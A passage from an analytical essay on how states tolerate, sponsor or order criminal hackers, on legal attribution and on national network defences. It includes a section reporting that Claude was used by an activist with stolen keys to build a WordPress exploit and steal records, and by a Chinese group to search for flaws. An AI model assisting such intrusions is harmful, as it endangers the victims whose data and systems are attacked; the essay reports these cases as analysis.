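| 1. Prohibited | helps to stop the attack | Spain, 2024: police detain a person who helped run servers for the ransomware group LockBit |
| 2. Prohibited but inadequate | cooperates but cannot stop it | Philippines, 2000: prosecutors drop the case against the suspected author of the ILOVEYOU virus because no law covers it |
| 3. Ignored | knows of it but takes no official action | Russia: leaders of the Trickbot group on the EU's Most Wanted list |
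| 4. Encouraged | urges attackers on as a matter of policy | Russia, 2007: patriotic hackers attack Estonian websites |
| 5. Shaped | gives attackers some support | Iran, from 2012: money for student hackers who attack the United States |
| 6. Coordinated | suggests targets or other details | Ukraine, 2022: "IT Army" volunteers attack Russian sites that an official channel lists |
| 7. Ordered | directs proxies to attack | Russia, before 2019: Evil Corp's operations against NATO countries |
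| 8. Rogue-conducted | loses control of its own hackers | Iran, until 2024: state-linked hackers help ransomware gangs |
| 9. Executed | attacks with forces it controls | Russia: a failed attack on Poland's power grid |
| 10. Integrated | combines its own forces with proxies | Russia: a military intelligence unit and criminal hackers |

The Spanish, Philippine and Ukrainian governments acted openly, so those three cases are easy to classify. The evidence for the other cases comes from leaks, intelligence or a rival government's claims. It is weakest for Estonia, because it shows that Russian hackers acted in support of their country more clearly than it shows what officials did to encourage them.

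In his book *Cyber Mercenaries*, Tim Maurer, then at the Carnegie Endowment, sorts states' relationships with proxies into three types, which Weber (2018) explains in a review of the book, *States and Their Proxies in Cyber Operations*. In delegation, the state hands a task to a proxy and keeps effective control over it. In orchestration, the state gives money or logistical help to a group that already shares its aims, as Iran did with the students. In sanctioning (in the sense of approving), the loosest type, the state makes attacks possible by ignoring them.

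Maurer's types describe a lasting relationship between a state and a group, while Healey's grades describe the state's part in a particular attack. A gang may rob hospitals for its own profit and steal documents for an intelligence service in the same month, so analysts who use one label for all its attacks will misjudge one of them.

Neither scheme measures how responsible a government is in Barak's sense. Maurer's proxies include American defence contractors such as Raytheon and Booz Allen Hamilton, which work under public contracts and on a "tight leash". Maurer thinks China mostly ignored its patriotic hackers until about 2003, then supported them, and has moved towards direct control under Xi Jinping.

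### How the grade limits the response

Police cooperation works at the first grade, and at the second if other countries supply the missing laws, training or staff. When a government ignores or encourages the attackers, asking it to arrest them may only warn them. Other countries can still freeze the attackers' money, go after their suppliers abroad and charge them with crimes, which makes it risky for them to travel. Britain, the United States and Australia took this approach with Media Land, a Russian hosting company that the UK government links to ransomware attacks on British telecoms companies.

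If a state supports, coordinates or orders the attacks, other governments can also sanction its officials or expel its diplomats. A rogue operation calls for more caution, because the government may be willing to discipline its own people if it can avoid embarrassment.

A country that underestimates a state's role in a cyber attack will ask for help from the people who ordered it, while overestimating that role may start a conflict with a government that had no part in the attack. *Honing Cyber Attribution*, a paper about when states delegate attacks, addresses overestimation and concludes that state backing is likely under fewer conditions than analysts tend to assume.

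How involved a state is with an attacker also affects how much compute the attacker may have. A gang that the state ignores has only the chips it can rent or steal, while a group that acts on a state's orders might be able to use the state's chips.

### Conti and Trickbot

Conti, a ransomware group that grew out of the malware gang Trickbot, declared its support for Russia when the invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022. Within days, someone published tens of thousands of its internal messages. The messages are unusually direct evidence of how criminals talk about the state in private.

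*Dark Covenant 3.0*, a study of Russian cybercrime by the security company Recorded Future, describes several contacts between the criminal group Conti and Russian intelligence services. A Conti member called Professor supplied a list for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, to review. Some researchers think it listed Conti's past victims, so that the GRU could attack them again. Professor also had "paying" contacts in the SVR, the foreign intelligence service, and knew they wanted information about COVID-19. It is unclear whether they paid him or he bribed them. Conti supposedly targeted people at Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, for the FSB, a Russian security service. In July 2020 Conti broke into Academi, an American military contractor, and the Russian government seems to have received some of the files.

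The messages prove that senior members discussed such contacts, but not that an agency gave orders, since criminals boast to each other and the leak contains only their side. Recorded Future claims in its summary that leaked communications expose "direct, tasking-level coordination", but in its detailed discussion it calls the evidence of tasking at Conti anecdotal, which fits the messages better.

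The evidence that Russia tolerates criminal groups is stronger. In May 2025 German police announced that four Trickbot members had been added to the EU's Most Wanted list, including Vitalii Kovalev, whom the police consider the leader of Conti. As of September 2025, Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against any of them. Russia can't plausibly claim not to know who they are. Its reasons for leaving them alone have to be inferred, and could include bribes, political friends and their usefulness to the intelligence services.

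### Evil Corp

Britain has made a more specific accusation about Evil Corp, a Moscow group that stole from banks before it turned to ransomware. According to the National Crime Agency's *Further members of Evil Corp cyber crime group exposed* (2024), Russian intelligence services tasked the group before 2019 with cyber attacks and espionage against NATO countries. Eduard Benderskiy, a former senior FSB official and the father-in-law of the group's leader, Maksim Yakubets, connected the group to the intelligence services. After the United States charged and sanctioned members in December 2019, Benderskiy arranged security for the senior ones and made sure Russian authorities did not pursue them.

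This finding comes from investigators who worked with the FBI and the Australian police, so it deserves more weight than boasts in a chat. But teiss' *UK sanctions cyber crime gang it says Russia charged with attacking NATO* notes that the agency gave no further details of the tasking, and outsiders can't check which attacks the services ordered. HSToday's *Russia’s FSB Protected Evil Corp Gang That Carried Out Nato Cyber-Attacks* reports that the agency also considers Evil Corp's relationship with the state unusually close. The case shows that tasking happens, but not that it is typical of Russian gangs.

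This case is also the best evidence of what sanctions can do when an arrest is impossible. The National Crime Agency says that the American sanctions damaged the group's reputation and made it harder to collect ransoms. Many members abandoned their online accounts and travelled less, and the harm attributed to the group fell significantly. But the group adapted by giving up mass attacks to concentrate on companies with high earnings, and some members began using other gangs' ransomware, including LockBit's. The agency is judging a campaign that it took part in, though it does report these adaptations.

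### The accusations of July 2026

Britain and the EU imposed new sanctions on Russian cyber networks in July 2026. In *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, the UK government accuses Russian intelligence services of tasking cybercriminals to collect information for Russia's military and foreign policy. It says that the GRU's Unit 29155 worked with criminals, including a company called IMPULS, to recruit hackers from Russian universities. It also blames the FSB's Centre 16 for the attack on Poland's power grid, which could have left 500,000 people without power in winter. The sanctions cover developers of the Trickbot and Conti malware, according to *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* (Koroleva, 2026).

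Criminals use a program called Lumma Stealer to collect passwords from infected computers, and the British government says that Russia used these passwords for espionage around the world. An agency can benefit from thousands of such thefts without directing them or choosing the victims, because it can buy the passwords like any other customer or demand them from a seller it has power over. The claim about Russia, like the finding on Evil Corp, is a government's conclusion, and Britain has not published the evidence behind it.

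### REvil and the conditional safe haven

In January 2022 the FSB announced raids on REvil, a ransomware group whose victims included many American companies, and said it had acted on information from the United States. Recorded Future, which dates the arrests to 2023, says courts gave suspended sentences. But news reports describe prison terms of four and a half to six years for four members in October 2024, and the release of four others in June 2025 because they had already served their time in custody. In either case, most members received lighter sentences than an American court would probably have given them.

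The arrests make it hard to believe that Russia lacks the means to catch such people, and so does the case of Cryptex, a cryptocurrency exchange that laundered criminal money. American and European authorities seized its infrastructure in September 2024. About a week later, Russian investigators announced nearly 100 arrests and the seizure of $16 million in roubles. Recorded Future argues that nobody could have prepared an operation of that size in a week, so the Russian authorities had probably been watching Cryptex for some time. If so, Russia had chosen to ignore the exchange, and its conduct fits Healey's third grade better than the second.

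Russia shelters cybercriminals on certain conditions. Gangs have long avoided victims in Russia and other former Soviet states. Recorded Future found that ransomware operators now also forbid attacks on the BRICS countries, which include China, India and Brazil, presumably to avoid embarrassing the Russian government. Money launderers seem to have less protection than hackers who can supply intelligence. But the evidence for this difference is a few public cases, and leaked chats mention detentions that the Russian press never reported.

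### A Chinese contractor and an Iranian sideline

China's best-known hacking contractor is i-Soon, a private security company. In February 2024 someone posted hundreds of its internal files online, including chats, contracts and sales material. The files showed that its customers included Chinese police, intelligence and military bodies. In March 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers. Prosecutors say i-Soon billed roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and dealt with at least 43 offices of the police and the Ministry of State Security.

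According to the prosecutors, i-Soon sometimes hacked at an agency's request and sometimes chose the victims itself, then looked for a buyer. The first kind fits Healey's seventh grade, an attack ordered by the state. The second is harder to place because the state creates the market but doesn't pick the target. The leaked files are good evidence of who bought what, but the prosecutors' account of particular break-ins is still an allegation because no court has tried the defendants.

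State hackers can also work for criminals. In August 2024 the FBI and CISA described an Iranian group, often called Pioneer Kitten, that stole secrets for its government and helped ransomware gangs break into American organisations for a share of the ransom. According to the FBI, the group did not tell the gangs it was in Iran. The FBI also thought Tehran had probably not approved the ransomware work, partly because the hackers worried that their government was watching their cryptocurrency. If the FBI is right, a victim could have mistaken private theft by state hackers for an attack by the Iranian state.

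### When the law blames the state

Finlay and Payne explain in *The Attribution Problem and Cyber Armed Attacks* that a victim can hold a state responsible for an attack only if the law attributes the attack to that state. The usual starting point for attribution is the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Article 8 attributes a private group's conduct to a state if the group carries it out on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

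The International Court of Justice has set a high standard for the control that makes a state responsible for a group's acts. In 1986 it held that financing, training and equipping the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, did not make the United States responsible for everything they did. The United States had to have effective control of the particular operations. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later applied a looser test to organised armed groups, but the court kept its own test in 2007. *Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution* describes the rules as few and open-ended, which leaves room for argument over whether a hint from an intelligence officer or a standing offer to buy stolen data makes a state responsible.

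On Healey's scale, Article 8 clearly covers attacks that a state orders, might cover some that it coordinates, and does not cover those it merely ignores or encourages. A state is also responsible for attacks by its own officials when they exceed their orders, but probably not when they carry out attacks on the side for private gain.

*Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026), a statement by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), refers to groups that act under Russia's "instruction, direction or control, or in support of its strategic objectives". The wording up to "control" closely follows Article 8. Supporting Russia's strategic objectives is a political relationship that would not be enough in court, and the statement doesn't specify which groups fit each description.

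Attribution alone does not permit a military response. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyberspace's Other Attribution Problem* explains that a victim must meet two legal thresholds before it may use force in self-defence. The second is the severity of the attack, and the theft of a company's files is unlikely to meet it. The victim is then left with measures such as prosecutions and diplomatic protests.

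**The duty to stop attacks from one's territory.** Some lawyers want to hold states responsible for harm they knowingly allow, which would avoid the need to prove that a state controlled the hackers. *A Cyber Duty of Due Diligence* presents this as a possible answer to anonymity, since a victim who cannot identify the hacker could still act against the state that allowed the attack. The International Court of Justice recognised a general duty of this kind in 1949, in a case about mines in Albanian waters. States disagree about whether it binds them in cyberspace. The Netherlands says it does, while Britain said in 2021 that states' practice did not yet establish such a rule.

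A binding duty on states to act against cyber attacks from their territory would make it easier to blame Russia for protecting wanted ransomware leaders. It would also burden the states that hold most of the world's compute. If a hacker in Moscow runs an attack on rented or stolen chips in Virginia, part of the attack comes from American territory. The duty would probably require only reasonable efforts once a government knows of an attack, but the United States might often be notified of attacks like this.

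### When skill no longer identifies the attacker

Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign that a state was behind it, because few others had enough skilled people. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic writes that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". The report describes criminals, lone activists and spies who all ran campaigns against several victims. A year earlier, such campaigns would have needed many specialists.

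The activist, a French speaker, used stolen AI keys to attack European political parties, news organisations and think tanks for a month in the spring of 2026. With Claude's help, the attacker developed an exploit for an undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress and took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns. The exploit worked on at least four sites, and some of the records contained people's political opinions. Investigators who saw only the targets and the new exploit might well have suspected a foreign intelligence service.

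A small calculation shows how much the clue has lost. Suppose that states and other attackers are equally likely at first, and that 60% of state attacks look sophisticated but only 5% of the others do. These are invented figures. The probability that a sophisticated attack comes from a state is then

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05) ≈ 92%

If AI raises the share among other attackers to 40%, the probability falls to

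0.60 / (0.60 + 0.40) = 60%

The Changsha group used Claude to search security products for unknown flaws. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes the group as two undergraduates running an exploit foundry. Anthropic describes the students as only part of the group, so the case is weaker evidence of what two students can do alone.

Much of what the group did resembled an intelligence agency's work. It scouted government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia, and tried its exploits on several governments' devices. Thirteen AI agents collected public material, including US military documents, on a schedule. Another program summarised and scored the material in the style of intelligence reports and sent the results to a portal.

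Other details suggest that the group's members were ambitious students. The one looking for a job had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing at another, QiAnXin. A collection of working exploits would presumably impress an employer. The group's break-ins inside China also fit this reading. The public evidence doesn't show whether the students were working for a customer, hoping to find one or building a portfolio.

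Losing this clue probably affects the first days of an investigation most. The findings on Conti, Evil Corp and i-Soon came from leaked messages, police work and company records, which would be just as useful if AI had done all the hacking. AI companies can also supply new evidence. Anthropic learned about the students' courses and job applications, which a victim's logs would be unlikely to show. Investigators lose this evidence when attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines.

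### Whether states give proxies AI

A state could go beyond tolerating a gang and give it AI tools or compute. The British and EU statements of July 2026 mention recruitment, tasking and stolen passwords, but not AI supplied by the Russian state. Anthropic's account of the Changsha group doesn't mention state-supplied compute either. Secret help would be hard for outsiders to detect, so its absence from these accounts is weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

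A proxy can already afford the AI for ordinary intrusions, so state compute would matter mainly for finding unknown software flaws. If China lent a contractor 1% of its AI chips, the contractor would have about 20,000 H100-equivalents, over a hundred times as many as a large ransomware gang could rent. A proxy would therefore be worth investigating for state support if it searched for flaws on a scale far beyond its income, or used a model that its developer had never released.

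Under the reasoning in the Nicaragua case, lending chips to a contractor would not by itself make the contractor's attacks the state's own acts. The loan could still break other rules of international law, as the court found that American support for the Contras did. It would also risk exposing the state's involvement, because data centres keep records and criminals discuss their links to states, as Conti's leaked chats show.

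### What the host state gains and risks

*Projecting Power* (Mannan, 2020) explains that states use proxies partly to hide their own role and escape international law. Proxies are also useful when there is little public support for an ordinary military operation. A government that tolerates criminals can gain stolen information, a reserve of skilled people and, where officials take bribes, a share of the criminals' income.

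The main drawback for states that use proxies is weaker control over what they do. According to Weber, Maurer argues that states should want tighter control to manage escalation and to keep dangerous tools from spreading. In 2021 a profit-seeking gang believed to operate from Russia attacked Colonial Pipeline, an important supplier of fuel to the eastern United States. The attack created a diplomatic problem for Moscow, which faced American pressure and the risk of retaliation, and it led to a short period of limited cooperation against ransomware.

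AI probably increases this risk. AI agents used by ShinyHunters affiliates took login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. At that speed, a tolerated group could attack a hospital network or a friendly country's ministry before the state that tolerates the group knew about the attack. AI may also weaken a state's control over its proxies, because a group that can replace scarce specialists with software needs less help from an intelligence service.

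But AI could also give states less reason to hire outside talent, because their own officers could do more of the work. States may still want someone else to blame. In 2018, Maurer expected that serious consequences for attacks would push governments to control their proxies more tightly. If the consequences became only slightly more serious, he thought, the hackers would just spend more time and money hiding their tracks.

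## Open and centrally controlled national networks as targets

If two countries use the same amount of compute for defence, the one with more to defend is less safe. A country's attack surface is every point where someone can attack its networks, from a ministry's mail server to the controls of a water plant. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea control their networks more tightly than the United States does. Tight control lets a government cut foreign connections in an emergency and order repairs that an American agency could only recommend, and some analysts conclude that these four countries are harder to attack. Their advantage is smaller than this suggests, since hackers have still robbed an Iranian cryptocurrency exchange and grounded a Russian airline's flights.

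### Clarke and Knake's scores

In their 2010 book *Cyber War*, Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, and Robert Knake scored five countries on their ability to attack, ability to defend and dependence on computer networks. They gave more points for less dependence and added the three scores to get each country's total.

| Country | Offence | Defence | Low dependence | Total |
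|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 2 | 7 | 9 | 18 |
| Russia | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 |
| China | 5 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Iran | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| United States | 8 | 1 | 2 | 11 |

Rick Howard's *Book Review* (2013) discusses a book that ranks North Korea first despite its having the weakest offence, and the United States last despite its having the strongest. Howard, a former head of the US Army's computer emergency centre, explains that defence matters more than offence for a country that needs its networks to function. The book also gives governments credit for controlling their networks. According to Friedemann, who reviewed it on her website, it claims that the Chinese government can cut the country's network off from the rest of the world and scans incoming traffic for malware. In the United States, private companies own most of the infrastructure and resist regulation because security costs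 money.

The ranking depends on giving the three scores equal weight. If offence counts double, Russia leads with 23 points, China and North Korea tie at 20, the United States has 19 and Iran 16. If it counts triple, the United States moves to second place. The method also counts isolation twice, because North Korea's few foreign connections improve both its defence score (they are easy to cut) and its dependence score (little would stop working if they were cut). Much of that low dependence comes from poverty, which no government would choose as a means of protection.

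Later rankings disagree so much with the book and with each other that they are a poor basis for any calculation. In 2021 the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, put North Korea in the lowest of three tiers, with Indonesia and Malaysia, though experts told NK News that this underestimated its hackers. The institute put China in the second tier and expected poor security to help keep it there for at least a decade, according to TRT World. A year earlier, a Harvard index had ranked China's cyber defences first in the world, according to The Record's *Harvard researchers say these countries have the greatest cybersecurity skills*. The index's 2022 edition put the United States third for defence, behind Australia and Ukraine, according to SecureWorld.

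The dependence scores are also out of date. China had fewer than 500 million internet users in 2010 and now has more than 1.1 billion, many of whom pay for nearly everything by phone. China may now depend on its networks as much as the United States does.

### What China's filters stop

Nearly all traffic between China and the rest of the world passes through a few gateways run by state-owned telecoms companies. The Great Firewall, the national filtering system, blocks foreign websites at these gateways. It does this partly by interfering with DNS, the directory that converts website names into numerical addresses. When someone in China looks up a blocked website's name, the firewall sends back a false address before the real one arrives.

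In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) measured the filtering from Guangzhou and Nanjing. They sent lookups to addresses where no server existed, so any reply had to come from the filter. Of the 6.9 million names they tested, about 218,000 (3.2%) drew a false reply.

Blocking domain names is much less effective against an intruder than against a citizen who wants to read a foreign newspaper, because the intruder can connect from an address that isn't on any blocklist, rent a server inside China or email an infected file to someone who works there. Encryption hides most of what the intruder sends. The filter might still hinder the intruder later if malware has to contact a foreign server that the firewall blocks, or if the gateways keep records that investigators can search.

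Some rules do protect users. Sheffey and colleagues describe a document about a mobile network in Quanzhou that lists blocked gambling sites and fraudulent apps. It also lists sites whose Android app downloads the system should intercept, perhaps to help the censors identify VPN apps used to get around the firewall. The same equipment can serve security and censorship, but censorship gets much of the effort. According to Human Rights in China's *Largest Ever GFW Data Leak Exposes China's Online Censorship System*, China has also built provincial filtering systems separate from the national one, so even the filtering has many parts to secure.

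Closing the gateways altogether would stop an attacker who depends on a foreign connection. It would not remove malware already inside China or stop someone who controls a computer there, and it would interrupt the country's trade and banking.

### China's rule on reporting flaws

Since September 2021, companies that do business in China have had to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) explains that researchers may not publish a flaw before a fix exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. They also may not publish code that shows how to exploit it. The ministry enforced the rule by suspending a partnership with Alibaba's cloud company, which had failed to report a severe flaw in Log4j, software that much of the internet uses.

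The rule gives the government an early list of what needs repair, and other laws add pressure to act. Suppliers must maintain the security of their products for a set period, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). PwC's *China’s cyber reporting rule pushes limits of response readiness* (2026) reports that since November 2025, organisations have had between one and four hours to report the more serious security incidents.

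A list of unrepaired flaws is as useful for attack as for defence. The industry ministry shares the reports with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national emergency response centre. The centre's partners include a known contractor of the Chinese army and an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The Ministry of State Security also runs its own database of flaws, to which 151 companies contribute. Cary and Del Rosso count at least 1,190 researchers at these companies and at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. They consider it almost certain that the ministry evaluates the flaws for offensive use. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days and named the rule as a likely cause, but it had less than a year of data.

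In July 2025, Chinese groups exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, before Microsoft had released a complete fix. Microsoft had warned security companies in advance, including some in China, and Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether the warning had leaked. Nobody has publicly shown that it did. But in August Microsoft stopped sending sample exploit code to companies in countries, such as China, that require them to report flaws to the government, so Chinese security companies now get less help protecting their customers.

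The rule may also leave Chinese operators less informed. China's public database of flaws published fewer of them after the rule took effect. In 2022 it almost stopped publishing flaws in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations. Cary and Del Rosso think its managers were waiting for fixes. Withholding a flaw until it is fixed keeps the details from attackers, but operators who don't know about the flaw can't disconnect the affected machines in the meantime.

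American researchers report software flaws to companies voluntarily, for money or prestige. American intelligence agencies also keep some flaws secret, and the WannaCry attack of 2017 used an exploit that had leaked from one of these agencies. But American agencies have to find or buy these flaws, while the Chinese government receives many by law.

### Disconnection in Russia, Iran and North Korea

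Russia's 2019 "sovereign internet" law requires telecoms companies to install filtering equipment that the state regulator controls remotely. It also created a national copy of the DNS directory, so that Russian sites could keep working without the foreign one. The law's stated purpose is to keep the country online if foreigners cut it off. Russia has held several tests. During one in December 2024, people in Dagestan, Chechnya and Ingushetia lost access to many foreign services for about a day. Some services of the Russian company Yandex reportedly failed too, which suggests that domestic sites can depend on foreign ones in ways their owners haven't noticed.

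The regulator uses the same equipment to slow or block foreign platforms, which affects citizens every day. During an attack, the equipment can discard a flood of junk traffic from abroad. But it can't distinguish an employee from an intruder who has the employee's password, because it inspects traffic on telecoms networks, not activity inside a company.

Iran cut most foreign access for about a week in November 2019, during protests over fuel prices, while many domestic sites stayed up on a national network. It cut access again in June 2025, during the war with Israel, and this time officials cited cyber attacks as a reason. Predatory Sparrow, a hacking group that many researchers link to Israel, had just claimed attacks on the state-owned Bank Sepah and on Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The group destroyed about $90 million of Nobitex's cryptocurrency by sending it to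 addresses that nobody can use. The near-total blackout began later that day, too late to protect either victim. The blackout may have prevented further attacks, but it also left ordinary Iranians without foreign news during air strikes.

North Korea is the extreme case. Phaup (2022) puts its public websites at a few dozen, and Recorded Future's *North Korea’s Ruling Elite Are Not Isolated* describes internet access as the privilege of a small elite. Other North Koreans with a computer can use only a domestic network. According to Crowder's *Please don’t hack North Korea’s nuclear weapons* (2017), that network seems to run on a home-made version of Linux with serious flaws, but the authorities are careful never to connect a computer to both it and the internet. This separation therefore gives the domestic network protection that its software could not.

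In January 2022 Alejandro Caceres, an American security entrepreneur whom North Korean spies had targeted the year before, attacked North Korea's public network alone from his home in Florida. Using a laptop and some rented servers, he flooded the country's public websites with requests and kept all of them offline for more than a week, according to HITB's *A Vigilante Hacker Took Down North Korea’s Internet*. Important routers also failed at times, which cut off email from abroad. But as Caceres acknowledges in *North Korea Hacked Him. So He Took Down Its Internet*, North Koreans could still reach the rest of the internet, so the country's own hackers could presumably keep working.

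North Korea lost little in the attack, which fits the high score Clarke and Knake gave it for low dependence. But if its defences were the best of the five countries, as they also judged, it should have withstood one man. A network with few connections is easier for its owner to close, but also easier for an attacker to overwhelm. For this reason, Kenneth Geers, a cyber security expert quoted in Business Insider's *The US has been conducting a secret cyberwar against North Korea's nukes*, expects "an overwhelming victory for the West" in a cyber war.

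Completely disconnecting a network from the internet protects it better than filtering does, but attackers can still get in. The control systems at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz had no internet connection, so the makers of the Stuxnet malware, widely thought to be the United States and Israel, relied on infected portable drives to get it inside. Stuxnet is believed to have ruined about a thousand centrifuges. An operation like that requires intelligence work and luck, which extra compute doesn't provide.

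### America's private owners

Clarke and Knake's strongest criticism of the United States, as Howard summarises it, was that the military defended its own networks and the Department of Homeland Security defended the rest of the government's, but nobody had the job of defending private companies. Howard adds that the companies wanted it that way, because they distrusted the government's record and wanted only its intelligence. Congress has since created CISA, but it still cannot order most companies to fix anything.

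The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cyber security in their water system inspections. Three states and two industry groups sued, and the agency withdrew the instruction within months. A small utility with no security staff may face a group like Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that has hidden in American infrastructure.

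An advantage of divided ownership is that breaking into one water company does not give an attacker access to the next, and a failure in one town rarely spreads. But separate owners often depend on the same supplier. In 2024 a ransomware gang used a stolen password to enter Change Healthcare, which handles a large share of American medical claims. Hospitals and pharmacies across the country could not get paid, and the gang took data on about 190 million people.

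### Breaches of closed networks

In June 2022 an anonymous seller offered 23 terabytes of data for 10 bitcoin (then about $200,000) and claimed that it came from the Shanghai police and covered about a billion Chinese residents. Reporters phoned people listed in a free sample, and several confirmed their details, but no outsider has verified the full billion. Security researchers found that a control page for the database had been open to the internet without a password for more than a year. China's filtering of traffic at its border could not correct that mistake. Censors then removed discussion of the leak from Chinese social media, which made it harder for the people in the database to learn of the danger.

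Internal files from the developers of China's Great Firewall leaked in September 2025. Wu, in *Geedge & MESA Leak*, describes it as the largest leak of internal documents in the firewall's history. The files came from Geedge Networks, a company that builds filtering systems, and from a related laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Of the 572 gibibytes leaked, 463 are a store of software packages. The more revealing parts are about 60 gibibytes of source code and 50 of internal documents. It isn't publicly known how the files got out. If an employee copied them, the leak is little evidence of how well the network resists outsiders. It does show a weakness of central supply, because the same company's products filter traffic in at least five countries and one leak helps anyone who wants to study or evade all of them.

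The attack on Aeroflot, Russia's state-controlled airline, is better evidence about intruders. On 28 July 2025 the airline cancelled dozens of flights, and Russian prosecutors confirmed that hackers were responsible. Silent Crow and the Belarusian Cyber Partisans, two groups that support Ukraine, claimed that they had been inside the network for a year and had destroyed about 7,000 servers. The claim about the servers is doubtful, because the airline restored most of its schedule within days. The sovereign internet law had been in force for nearly six years, but it had not kept the attackers out.

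These cases show that central control doesn't always keep intruders out, but not whether closed networks suffer more breaches than open ones. American law requires many companies to report the theft of personal data, while Chinese authorities can suppress the news, so a count of known breaches would make China look safer than it is.

An open country can also defend itself well. The Republic of Agora (2025) argues that a liberal democracy cannot isolate its internet and should learn from Ukraine, where a decade of investment has limited the success of Russian attacks on power, banking and communications. Some attacks still succeeded. In December 2023 Russian hackers disabled Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and cut off about 24 million customers.

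### Shared software and single points of failure

Open and centrally controlled networks run much of the same software, so a new flaw in Windows or Linux exposes both. Friedemann repeats the book's claim that China obtained Microsoft's source code and made its own copies far more secure. Even if this is true, most of the country has not benefited, since most Chinese desktop computers still run ordinary Windows and most Chinese servers run Linux.

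China is trying to replace foreign software, which protected it in July 2024, when a faulty update from CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers and stopped flights and hospital appointments around the world. Few Chinese organisations use CrowdStrike, so China escaped most of the disruption. But if Beijing moves every ministry to the same domestic system, one flaw in it will expose them all, and fewer researchers abroad will be looking for that flaw.

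Central reporting of flaws creates a similar risk. The industry ministry's database collects descriptions of unfixed flaws, so a foreign intelligence service that broke into it would learn how to attack a large part of the Chinese economy.

### Who repairs flaws faster

AI is making software flaws easier to find, so safety will depend increasingly on how quickly organisations install the fixes. China can order a state-owned power company to install a fix immediately, while the United States can give such orders to only some organisations. CISA sets deadlines for civilian federal agencies to repair flaws that attackers are already using, and in 2024 the security company Bitsight found these agencies over 50% more likely to meet the deadlines than other organisations. This suggests that orders speed up repairs, although federal agencies may also have better staff than the average company.

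The open system has the advantage in finding flaws and writing fixes. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, seven teams' AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software and repaired 43 of them. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams agreed to publish their systems for others to use. Chinese companies' claims to have comparable tools remain untested. The United States has also given up some outside help in finding flaws. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022), which studied reports to Microsoft and the Linux company Red Hat, found that Chinese researchers were an important source of reported flaws. According to Cary and Del Rosso, reports from particular Chinese companies fell sharply after Washington put those companies on a trade blacklist.

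No public data compare how long Chinese and American organisations take to install the same fix. China is probably faster in an emergency that affects a few large state-owned companies, and the United States is probably faster in cloud computing, where a handful of companies can repair millions of customers' systems without asking each one. Small organisations are likely to be slow in both countries. The Shanghai database shows that even a government with the power to order a fix can fail to notice that one is needed.

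Neither open nor centrally controlled national networks seem to be keeping up with attackers. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2026* concluded that AI had given attackers the advantage by increasing the speed and scale of their work, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Microsoft sells security products, but it also sees attacks on very many customers.

When an American company publishes a fix for Linux, Chinese organisations can install it too. China therefore gets many of the benefits of open research while allowing less of it at home, and its government can also order organisations to act. Other countries get less in return, because China's reporting rule holds back some of what its own researchers find.

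### How unequal surfaces change the compute ratio

On the earlier figures, the United States is safe while a/d, China's attack fraction divided by the American defence fraction, stays below 7.2/k. Suppose that the United States has m times as many weak points to check as China, and that k is the value for a surface of China's size. With p as the share of fixes that American organisations install in time, the limit becomes

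a / d = 7.2 × p / (k × m)

If k is 1, there are twice as many weak points (m = 2) and half the fixes are installed in time (p = 0.5), the limit falls from 7.2 to 1.8. China would then need to devote less than twice as large a fraction of its compute to attack. For flaws in shared software, m is close to 1 however many organisations use the software, because one search covers them all.

Clarke and Knake's scores cannot be used to calculate m, because a score of 4 for low dependence does not mean half the exposure of a score of 2. Given how far China has moved online since 2010, a value between 1 and 2 seems more plausible than one near 7. A value near 7 would by itself cancel the American lead in compute.

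China's position as a defender is worse than its reputation suggests. It has about a seventh of the compute that the United States has, so if defence takes as much compute as attack (k = 1), China would have to use a share of its compute 7.2 times as large as the share the United States used to attack. If central control halved the compute China needed for defence, its share would still have to be 3.6 times as large.

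In the earlier example, the United States used 72,000 H100-equivalents for defence. Installing fixes soon enough to raise p from 0.5 to 0.9 would help it as much as adding 57,600 more, which would cost up to $2.9 billion a year to rent.

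## Who would belong to the defending majority

Private companies own most of the chips that the calculations so far have assigned to the United States as a single defender. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A defending majority would need these five companies to agree, or the American government to compel them, so it would be mainly American, with other countries in a secondary role. Other powers, including China, might join it against scam compounds or a runaway AI system, but not against their own hackers.

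### Corporate consent and government compulsion

The 71% is close to the 72% of AI compute located in the United States only by coincidence. The five companies also run data centres abroad, and other firms, such as xAI, own large sites in the United States.

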